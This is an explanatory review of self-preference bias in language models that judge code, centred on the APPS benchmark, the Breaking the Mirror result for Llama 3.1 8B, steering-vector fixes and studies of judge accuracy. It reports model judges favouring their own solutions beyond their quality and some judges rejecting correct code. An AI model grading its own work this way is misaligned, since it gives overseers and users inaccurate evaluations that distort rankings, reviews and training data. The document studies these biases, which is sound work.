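# Self-preference bias in code evaluation: why models overrate their own solutions on APPS and similar programming benchmarks

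## APPS, models as judges of code, and what self-preference means

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a large language model, when it grades answers, to favour its own by more than their quality warrants. Programmers and researchers increasingly use models to judge code written by models, sometimes by the same model. A judge that favours its own code would distort benchmark rankings, automatic code review and any training set built from its verdicts. In one measurement on the programming benchmark APPS, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B chose its own solution from a pair far more often than models that had written neither solution chose it.

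### The APPS benchmark

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Automated Programming Progress Standard (APPS), a set of 10,000 problems from coding practice and competition sites, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. Each problem is described in ordinary English, in 293 words on average, and the model has to solve it with a Python program. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing.

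APPS problems come in three levels of difficulty. Someone with a year or two of programming experience can solve the 3,639 introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. The 5,000 interview problems resemble questions in technical job interviews and may require data structures such as trees or graphs. The remaining 1,361 are at the level of the hardest school and university programming contests.

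A typical problem gives the program a string of digits from 1 to 9 and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. For the string 1234 the answer is 6, because 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234 are even. A test for this problem is an input paired with the output that a correct program must print. Hendrycks and colleagues show a solution by GPT-2, an early language model that they had trained further on code. It tries every possible start and end point, turns each substring into a number and checks whether it is divisible by two. The solution passes all 18 tests, but it is clumsy. Five substrings end at the fifth digit, and all of them are even if that digit is even, so a program could just add up the positions of the even digits.

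To score a solution, a testing program runs it on every input and compares what it prints with the expected output. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*, who built a set of judging questions from APPS, distinguish five outcomes for a test: the code has a syntax error and never starts, it crashes, it exceeds a time limit (two seconds in their set-up), it prints the wrong answer, or it succeeds. The problems in the test half of APPS have 21 tests each on average, and the benchmark's designers summarise the results in two ways. The test case average is the mean share of tests that a program passes. Strict accuracy gives credit only for a program that passes all of them:

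$$\text{strict accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\,s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the program for problem $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the lowest of these values for each problem, so a program that fails a single test scores 0. GPT-Neo, the best model in the 2021 experiments, passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but fully solved only 3.9% of the problems.

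When a model writes one program per problem, strict accuracy is the same as pass@1, the more common name today for the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts passes every test. GPT-Neo's score rose from 3.9% with one attempt to 5.5% with five. Those scores are now outdated, but researchers still use the problems. For example, *ARIADNE* (2026) tests a method for writing contest programs on them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that many wrong programs pass the APPS tests.

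Three other benchmarks matter for self-preference. MBPP+ consists of short Python exercises for beginners, with more thorough tests than the original MBPP. LiveCodeBench keeps adding newly published contest problems, which models are less likely to have seen in training. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 1,055 problems. SWE-bench gives the model real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and the model must change the project's code so that the relevant tests pass.

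### Why anyone asks a model to grade code

When a program has good tests, running them shows whether it is correct, regardless of who wrote it. Most experiments on code judges use these test results as the ground truth. But a lot of code has no good tests. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of model judges in software engineering, points out that someone has to design the tests and set up an environment to run them in, and that tests often miss unusual inputs. For some tasks, such as collecting data from websites or training an AI model, good tests are hard to write. Human review is the obvious alternative, but in a survey cited in the paper, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialist knowledge.

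Besides correctness, people care whether code is readable, how it handles errors, and whether a patch closes a security hole. The two ways of counting even substrings give the same answers, but most reviewers would still prefer the second.

Model judges are also used in coding agents, systems in which a model plans, edits files and runs tools in a loop. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges that rank candidate patches before compute is spent compiling and running them, and that decide whether a change is ready to merge or needs human review. A biased verdict in these systems can change which code goes into the product.

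*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such judges do not reflect what developers want very well. The study compared 13 judges with the choices that real developers had made between two pieces of model-written code. The best judges agreed with the developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. In chat-based programming, the judges preferred longer explanations and the developers preferred shorter ones.

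### Three forms of judging

A judge, in this literature, is a language model that someone asks to grade or compare answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and described its two commonest forms. In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. A short prompt for code might read:

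> Below are a programming problem and two solutions, A and B. Decide which one solves the problem correctly. Pay no attention to their order or length. Reply with "A", "B" or "tie".

The problem and the two programs follow. For a single rating, the prompt contains only one program and the last line becomes "Rate this solution from 1 to 10". A third form is the checklist, a series of yes-or-no questions whose answers add up to a grade. The questions might ask whether the program reads its input in the stated format, works on a string of length one, and is fast enough for the longest input. The criteria that Mittal and colleagues extracted to explain verdicts after the fact, such as clarity and error handling, could also be checklist items.

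Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 comparisons per problem, while rating them individually takes ten ratings. But ratings can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warn that they may shift when the judge model changes. For code, Jiang and colleagues found that pairwise comparison worked better than single ratings. A checklist leaves less room for the judge's general impression, but someone has to think of the right questions.

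The prompt can also make the judge solve the problem before grading. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, with two verdicts on each. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. This fell to 6 when it had to work out the solution first, and to 3 when the prompt included an answer GPT-4 had produced separately. GPT-4 could solve some of these questions when given them alone, so being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will grade it correctly when it also sees a plausible wrong answer.

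### Position bias

The order of the answers is well known to affect the verdicts of pairwise judges. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open chatbot. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt included an instruction not to let the order matter. A researcher who used only one order would have found that ChatGPT strongly preferred either its own answers or Vicuna's, depending on the order chosen.

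Position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of 80 verdicts between Vicuna and ChatGPT, but only 4 of 80 between Vicuna and the weaker Alpaca-13B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the bias much smaller in models that reason at length before they answer, and generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is well below that size.

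Models that judge code are also sensitive to the order in which they see the answers. Mittal and colleagues report that on code completions, GPT-5 agreed with developers in 62.7% of the cases where its verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, but its accuracy over all cases was 54.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 68.1% and 55.6%.

Researchers usually correct for position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and call everything else a tie. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also count a win when one verdict names a winner and the other is a tie. Wang and colleagues average the scores from both orders.

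Under either of the first two rules, a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first will produce only ties and never count as having chosen its own answer. A low self-preference figure for a weak judge may therefore reflect only inconsistency.

### Self-preference and self-preference bias

Self-preference is how often a judge chooses its own answer over another model's or rates it higher. Self-preference bias is the part of this preference that the quality of the answers does not justify. A judge that picks its own code in 90% of comparisons is not biased if its code is better in those comparisons.

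The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide. Suppose three judges each compare their own programs with a rival's on 100 problems, and on every problem exactly one of the two programs passes the tests. The numbers are invented:

| Judge | Own program is correct | Picks own when it is correct | Picks own when it is wrong | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
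| Q | 90 | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| R | 50 | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% |

P is a perfect judge. Q picks its own program as often as P does, nine times out of ten, but it does so whether or not the program works. R picks its own program less often than P but is still biased, because its program was better in only 45 of the 70 cases where R chose it. Chen and colleagues call a judge's choice of its own answer legitimate when that answer is better and harmful when the other answer is better. All of P's choices of its own program are legitimate, while 9 of Q's and 25 of R's are harmful.

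A harmful choice can also be a mistake. A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong program over a rival's correct one half of the time, and it would reject its own correct program just as often. A judge biased toward its own programs makes the first error more often than the second. R, for example, rejects 50% of its rival's correct programs but only 10% of its own. Even this difference doesn't establish the cause, because a judge that misread the problem when it wrote its program may well misread it again when it grades.

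When there are no tests to show which answer is correct, researchers need another standard, such as the majority vote of impartial judges (models that wrote neither answer).

### First reports, and the case for using code

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for this bias, which they called self-enhancement bias, in judgments of chatbot answers. They compared the win rates given by model judges with those given by human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They drew no conclusion because they had so little data. They also noted that a controlled experiment would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

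*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied summaries of news articles, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as both writers and judges. It detected favouritism without human ratings by having two models judge the same pairs of summaries, with one summary from each model in every pair. If the two judges agreed about quality, the first model's preference for its own summaries and the second's preference for its own would add up to 1. The totals were above 1, so at least one judge in each pair was too generous to itself, although the sum cannot show which. The paper also linked the bias to a model's ability to recognise its own text. It found more self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, whereas an earlier study of question answering by Koo and colleagues had found less.

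More recently *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that multimodal judges, which handle images as well as text, still tend to score their own answers higher.

Self-preference is hard to measure in chat and summarization because nobody can say for certain which of two decent answers is better. When a strong model prefers its own, that may be bias or good judgement. Code largely avoids this problem because programs can be tested. Chen and colleagues run both programs in each pair against the tests and keep the pairs in which one passes and the other fails, so every comparison has a right answer that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. When both programs pass or both fail, the tests don't show which is better, and a judge that still prefers its own may be responding to style.

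## Llama 3.1 8B judging its own APPS solutions

*Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about news summaries, but a single plot in an appendix shows the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to its own APPS solutions in pairwise comparisons. According to the caption, Llama "markedly overestimates itself", and its average was far above the score that impartial judges gave it. The text doesn't give either number or describe how the test was run on code. The best available guide to the procedure is the paper's detailed method for summaries.

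### The method, as used on news summaries

The researchers took 1,000 articles from XSUM, a collection of news stories for testing summarization. Llama and GPT-3.5 each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article, and Llama then picked the better of the two. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 because it performs about as well as Llama on this task. With a much weaker model, Llama could have correctly picked its own summary nearly every time.

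Three models from other developers, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the same pairs, and their majority vote served as the correct verdict. All the judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order. They don't report how many they discarded, but it could be a large share. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other commercial models judged chatbot answers, and swapping the order changed more than 45% of the verdicts.

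Llama judged the summaries under two conditions. In one, the prompt did not identify who had written them and asked for "1" or "2". In the other, the prompt labeled which summary was Llama's own.

The study compares two quantities. A model that has to answer "1" or "2" assigns a probability to each, so every comparison yields a probability that Llama picks itself. The average of these probabilities is the self-assessed score:

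$$\text{self-assessed score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i(\text{own})\qquad\qquad \text{impartial score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $g_i$ is 1 if most of the impartial judges prefer Llama's answer in pair $i$ and 0 if they prefer the other one. The impartial score is therefore the share of pairs that Llama deserves to win in the panel's opinion. An invented example with five programming problems shows how the two fit together:

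| Problem | Probability that Llama picks its own program | Impartial votes for Llama's program | Majority prefers Llama's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 of 3 | no |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0 of 3 | no |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1 of 3 | no |

The probabilities average 0.80, and the panel prefers Llama's program on two of the five problems (0.40), so the gap is 0.40. Llama's self-preference is legitimate on the first two problems and harmful, or "illegitimate" in the paper's wording, on the other three.

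On the real summaries, Llama overrated its own work much more when it was shown which summary was its own. The plots in the first version of *Breaking the Mirror* give an impartial score of 0.48, meaning the panel rated the two models about equal. Llama's self-assessed score was 0.52 with authorship hidden and 0.72 with authorship shown, so the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.24.

A small gap doesn't mean that Llama judged well. If we count choices instead of probabilities, the gap is the share of pairs in which Llama wrongly picks its own summary minus the share in which it wrongly rejects it. With authorship hidden, the two shares were roughly equal, but both may have been large.

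It is also unclear how much of the increase from 0.52 to 0.72 came from the authorship labels themselves. The prompt printed in the paper for this condition includes the instruction "Consider your own writing preferences when making this decision", which comes close to asking the judge to favour itself. It also asks for the answer "Mine" or "Other" instead of a number, and wrongly states that the writers were asked for three or four lines of highlights, when they were asked for one sentence. The sample exchanges in the appendix use a plainer prompt, with the labels "your response" and "other model's response" and no mention of preferences. If the plainer prompt produced the 0.72, the labels are a more plausible cause.

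*Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs* describes an earlier hackathon project with the same two models, in which Llama preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 77.5% of cases. Those summaries were 100 words long, and the project kept only verdicts that Llama gave confidently and repeated when the order of the summaries changed. The project also checked quality only roughly, using the two models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that doesn't show which model writes better summaries. Still, the gap between 77.5% and 0.52 suggests that a figure for Llama's self-preference is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

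### What is missing from the APPS result

Most of those details are missing for APPS. Neither the caption nor the text states whether Llama's own program was labelled as such. On summaries, the gap was 0.04 or 0.24 depending on labelling, so "far above" could mean that Llama favours its own code even without a label, or that it mostly responds to the label.

The paper also doesn't name the opponent. GPT-3.5 is the natural guess, though two models that summarize news equally well may not program equally well. The opponent matters because a judge that can't tell good code from bad can produce a large gap without any favouritism. Suppose the impartial judges prefer Llama's program in only 20% of pairs, and Llama can't tell which program is better, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. Its self-assessed score is then 0.50 and the gap is 0.30. An average self-assessed score well above 0.5 would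 rule out pure guessing, but the text doesn't give the average. Some of the same researchers later designed a control for problems that are too hard for the judge.

The text gives no sample size either. An impartial score of 0.40 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 pairs and about 3 points with 1,000. A gap of 0.40 would be clear even with 50 pairs, but a gap of 0.10 would not.

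The researchers checked Llama's judgments against those of a panel of larger models. This is a stranger choice for code than for summaries, because they could have used the APPS tests, as *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* does with another benchmark's tests. The larger models are presumably better at reading code, but they can make mistakes too. If both programs in a pair are wrong, which is likely on the harder problems, the panel's vote may depend on little more than which one looks better.

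The researchers describe their work outside summarization as preliminary. The plot gives reason to suspect that Llama overrates its own code, but it doesn't measure by how much.

### Impartial judges as a yardstick

*Beyond the Surface* gives the most explicit argument for using other models as the standard. It starts from a simple model of a verdict. The judge sees the difference in quality between its own answer and the rival's, written $\delta$, and adds a bonus $b$ for its own. The probability that it picks its own answer is

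$$P(\text{own})=\sigma(\delta+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1 and large negative ones close to 0. An impartial judge has no bonus, so it picks the same answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The paper's measure, the DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge), is the average of

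$$\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)$$

over all questions. A positive score indicates self-preference bias. In the earlier example, if all pairs had the same difference in quality, an impartial score of 0.40 would mean that $\delta$ is about −0.4, and a self-assessed score of 0.80 would mean that $\delta+b$ is about 1.4. The bonus is then about 1.8.

The same bonus has much less effect when one answer is clearly better. If $\delta$ is 3, an impartial judge already picks the model's own answer 95% of the time, and a bonus of 1.8 raises this only to 99%. A model that writes much better answers than its rival can therefore be strongly biased and still have a DBG score near zero.

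In practice, the paper counts wins. It averages the judge's probabilities over both answer orders, and the answer with the higher average wins the pair. On the five invented problems, Llama would win all five in its own judgment and two in the panel's, which gives a DBG score of 60% instead of a gap of 0.40, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

One comparison in the paper shows why an outside standard is useful. Qwen2.5-72B, judging its own chatbot answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. A panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated itself. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because Llama 70B gave it only 50.0% on the same pairs.

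The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which Roytburg and colleagues used, had a DBG score of 6.1% when paired with Qwen2.5-7B. That is a modest bias, fairly close to the gap on summaries with authorship hidden. The paper included no programming tasks.

The formula assumes that the judge assesses the difference in quality correctly and then adds a bonus for its own answers, but small models often misjudge quality. The paper's highest score for an instruction-tuned model, 41.7%, belongs to the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Its answers can rarely have been better, so a judge choosing at random would also have scored over 40%. The paper concludes that larger models are less biased, but part of that trend may arise because larger models are better judges.

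The panel seems to be better at estimating an overall win rate than at judging individual cases. In *Beyond the Surface*, people compared answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to 100 instructions. They preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of cases, and the panel did in 66%. But people and the panel agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, and two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 54.

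The current version of *Breaking the Mirror* includes a similar check, with more troubling results. Human annotators agreed with the impartial judges on 80.2% of the summary pairs overall, but on only 43.8% of the pairs where the study had labelled Llama's choice as biased, which is less than the 50% a coin toss would give. Unless the annotators could declare a tie, they sided with Llama on most of those pairs.

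Some drop is expected, because a choice counts as biased only when Llama and the panel disagree, and the panel is wrong more often in those cases than overall. Suppose the panel is right on 80% of pairs and Llama, independently, on 70%. In 100 pairs they will disagree on 38, and the panel will be right on 24 of those, or 63%. The actual figure was well below 63%. Either Llama judged these summaries nearly as well as the panel did, or the differences between the summaries were too small for anyone to judge reliably.

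This matters somewhat less for the APPS plot, because the plot compares averages and the panel's errors may partly cancel out. They won't cancel if the panel favors one author's style of code, and the paper reports no human check or test results for APPS that could reveal such a bias.

More recent models also rate their own answers more highly than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Part of this gap arises because the other judges were also ranking their own answers, and moving those up pushes the rest down. A simple calculation suggests that this accounts for about 0.15 of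 the 1.22 places.

Showing these models who had written each answer weakened the effect slightly, by 0.09 places. With Llama, showing authorship made the gap six times as large. The difference may come from the models, the task or the wording of Llama's prompt.

### Steering Llama away from its own summaries

Roytburg and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining the model. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. The right vector can make a model more or less likely to behave in a certain way.

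The team built vectors by two methods. The first, contrastive activation addition, averages the activations from cases where Llama's verdict was unbiased and subtracts the average from cases where it was biased:

$$v=\overline{h}_{\text{unbiased}}-\overline{h}_{\text{biased}}$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer. If the two groups differ only in bias, the vector $v$ points from biased verdicts towards unbiased ones. The second method takes cases where Llama confidently preferred its own summary and the panel preferred GPT-3.5's, and adjusts a vector in 20 small steps to make GPT-3.5's summary the more likely choice.

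For comparison, the researchers tried a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference but told it to choose its own answer if that was objectively better. They also fine-tuned Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The panel's choice was the preferred response. The first version of the paper reports how many of Llama's original verdicts each method reversed:

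| Method | Biased choices reversed | Legitimate self-preferences reversed | Correct choices of GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimized vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

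A good method would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two. The contrastive vectors reversed 97% of the biased choices, but they also reversed 87% to 93% of the choices in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. They left most votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. This is roughly what would happen if Llama voted for GPT-3.5 most of the time. The optimized vector for hidden authorship also reversed 97% of the biased choices, along with about half of the correct votes, both for Llama's own summaries and for GPT-3.5's.

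Suppose that, of 100 verdicts by Llama, 30 are biased, 30 are legitimate self-preferences and 40 are correct choices of GPT-3.5, so 70 are correct at the start. The contrastive vector for shown authorship corrects 29 of the biased verdicts but overturns 28 of the legitimate self-preferences and 8 of the correct choices of GPT-3.5, leaving 63 correct. Fine-tuning corrects only about 15 biased verdicts but overturns few correct ones, leaving 78 correct. Only fine-tuning is worth using in this example, because the vector lowers overall accuracy even though it corrects more biased verdicts.

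The figures for the prompt are hard to believe. Taken literally, they mean that a warning about bias reversed every legitimate self-preference and not one biased choice, even though Llama had picked its own summary in both groups and couldn't see the panel's votes. The figures would make more sense as the share of correct verdicts that Llama kept.

The paper sorts verdicts into three groups, which leave out the cases where Llama underrated its own summary, choosing GPT-3.5's although the panel preferred Llama's. A method that shifts Llama's choices towards GPT-3.5's summaries would presumably not correct these. The human check also casts doubt on the 97%, since people disagreed with the panel on more than half of the choices labelled biased. Reversing nearly all of those choices brings Llama closer to the panel but may take it further from human readers.

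The researchers suggest that harmful self-preference may correspond to a single direction in the activations, while legitimate self-preference and correct votes for the rival are stored in other directions or in a more complicated form. They also mention position bias as a possible reason for the poor results and recommend rating answers individually in future work. In the earlier hackathon project, the problem was instead that the best vector switched about 85% of Llama's votes for GPT-3.5 to votes for Llama, but only about 26% of its votes for itself to votes for GPT-3.5.

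Roytburg and colleagues tested their vectors only on summaries, so whether one would change Llama's verdicts on APPS programs is unknown.

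## How accurately models judge APPS solutions by any author

A model that grades all code badly will sometimes overrate its own without favouring it. Zhao and colleagues built a set of judging questions from APPS, called *CodeJudge-Eval*, which shows how badly models graded code in 2024. The judges they tested included Llama 3.1 8B, the model that seemed to overrate its own APPS solutions.

### CodeJudge-Eval

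Sixteen models, from GPT-4 to small open ones, wrote a Python program for each of the 5,000 problems in the test half of APPS. Zhao and colleagues ran these 80,000 programs on the tests and recorded how each one failed. They kept only the problems with many tests (more than 20 for introductory, 80 for interview and 40 for competition problems), which left 457. For each of these problems, they randomly chose one program per type of result, which gave a final set of 1,860 programs.

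The judge sees a problem and one program, and picks the program's result from a list. The easiest version has three options: the program is correct, it has a syntax error, or it starts but fails at least one test. The hardest version has nine, which distinguish wrong answers, crashes, timeouts and their combinations. With the standard prompt, the judge must answer with a single letter, so it can't reason in writing first.

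In one example from the paper, the task is to find the number up to x with the largest digit sum, or the largest such number if there is a tie. A faulty program lowers the first digit that isn't a 9 by one and turns all later digits into 9s. It gives the right answer for both examples in the problem statement, printing 99 for 100 and 499 for 521. But for 48 it prints 39, although 48 has the same digit sum and is larger. A model that had written a correct solution to this problem still accepted the faulty program.

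Only 178 of the 1,860 programs are correct and 172 have syntax errors. The other 1,510 start but fail, so a judge that always picks that option is right 81% of the time. For this reason Zhao and colleagues prefer a measure called macro F1, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. For each category, they calculate

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's answers in that category that are right, and $R$ is the share of the category's programs that the judge finds. Macro F1 is the average over the categories, here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for the version with three options:

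| Judge or fixed strategy | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 38.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.1% | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 10.4% | 7.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 9.6% | 4.6 |
| Always "fails a test" | 81.2% | 29.9 |
| Random choice | 33.8% | 25.7 |
| Always "correct" | 9.6% | 5.8 |

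The weakest judges scored about as well as a judge that calls every program correct. Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better, with 242 right answers. Even if all 242 were about programs that start but fail, it would have recognised only 16% of such programs. It may have mistaken some of the rest for syntax errors, and it gave no usable answer on 8% of the items, sometimes because it started to solve the problem instead of judging the program. But it most likely scored this low because it accepted most of the wrong code.

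GPT-4o, by contrast, probably picked "fails a test" most of the time, since it gave only 58 more right answers than a judge that always picks that option.

The scores also depend on the prompt and the size of the model. When Zhao and colleagues added one solved example, GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 38.2 to 52.5, but with two examples it fell to 26.6. An example with written reasoning helped GPT-4o and Claude in the nine-option version but hurt them in the three-option one. In the standard set-up, Llama's score rose from 11.8 to 28.0 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and hardly any further with the 405-billion-parameter model.

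Models of that period weren't good judges of APPS solutions even when they wrote out their reasoning. CodeJudge, Tong and Zhang's method for guiding GPT-3.5 through a slower analysis, reached 57% accuracy on APPS.

Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could hardly distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones on these problems, at least when it had to answer immediately. They don't break down the verdicts by author, so their results don't measure favouritism.

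### Judging functions from software projects

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) compared how models judged their own code and other models' code. Eight models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, and three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama) wrote Java and Python functions for CoderEval, a benchmark closer to ordinary software development than contest problems are. The same models then judged these functions and the human-written reference solutions. Each judge saw a description and one function, without the author's name, and had to decide whether the function was correct.

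The researchers measured agreement with the tests by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the test results and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, reached only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a function was correct.

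GPT-4-turbo judged Java functions more leniently than Python functions. In Java it accepted 50% of the wrong functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

GPT-4-turbo was much better at finding planted bugs. The researchers took functions that both GPT models had correctly accepted and broke each one with a small change. Both models rejected at least 88% of the broken versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless changes, such as a renamed variable or a rewritten loop. Its high detection rate may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to reverse its verdicts when code is edited.

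To look for self-preference bias, Crupi and colleagues calculated a bias coefficient, the share of functions that a judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests. GPT-4-turbo had a coefficient of 0.41 on its own Java functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 on the other seven models' functions. The other judges that performed reasonably well didn't overrate their own code more than other models' code.

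The paper calls GPT-4-turbo's self-bias minimal because a statistical test found only a negligible difference between its verdicts on its own code and on other models' code. But that test compares raw verdicts without adjusting for how much of the code was correct. The coefficient gives more reason to suspect bias. If GPT-4-turbo had accepted 50% of its own wrong functions, its average for all wrong Java code, at least 82% of its functions would have to be wrong for the coefficient to reach 0.41. That would be a high share for the strongest of the eight models, so it probably accepted more than 50% of its own wrong functions. It may have favoured its own code, or a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. The second explanation would fit GPT-3.5-turbo's code having the second-highest coefficient.

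All the judges had negative coefficients for human-written code, partly because all the human-written functions passed the tests, so a judge couldn't overrate them. But GPT-4-turbo also judged human-written code more harshly than model-written code. It rejected 47% of the human-written functions, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions.

The same study had five of the models rate short descriptions of code. GPT-4-turbo agreed fairly well with human raters on how complete the descriptions were and showed no bias towards its own.

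### Newer judges

Models that reason at length before answering have become much better judges. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges on pairs of programs for LiveCodeBench problems, one correct and one wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest macro F1 in *CodeJudge-Eval*, picked the correct program in only 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge in the study, picked it in 82%. It was right on only 62% of the hardest pairs, though Jiang and colleagues defined these as the pairs that strong judges most often got wrong.

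Accuracy also depended on which model had written the two programs in a pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on only 73% of its own. Gemini's programs were harder for other models to judge too. The average accuracy of twelve judges fell almost as much, from 79% to 62%, so Gemini's lower accuracy on its own pairs does not point to a blind spot for its own mistakes.

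These models are now more than a year old. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java functions. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy functions and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. That rejection rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

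Current judges therefore seem more likely to reject good code than to accept bad code, at least on short tasks. This is less certain for APPS, because most APPS problems are harder than these functions and the bugs in Farrag's study were planted. GPT-4-turbo's results suggest that planted bugs can be much easier to find than the mistakes models make on their own.

Many of the rejections in Farrag's study were also justified. Further checks found 79 functions that had passed the tests but failed on valid inputs, often because of very large numbers. With corrected labels, the judges had rejected only 3.7% of the correct functions. This figure may be slightly too low, because the search for hidden bugs concentrated on functions that the judges had rejected.

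### How far to trust the APPS tests

A test suite reveals only the bugs that its inputs trigger. If the tests for the digit-sum problem contained only 100 and 521, the faulty program would pass, and a judge that rejected it would be scored as wrong.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* measured how many of the programs that pass the APPS tests are actually wrong. A model with about a billion parameters wrote 10,000 programs for each problem. The researchers picked 50 problems at random from those the model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow. Because the sample was only 50 programs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

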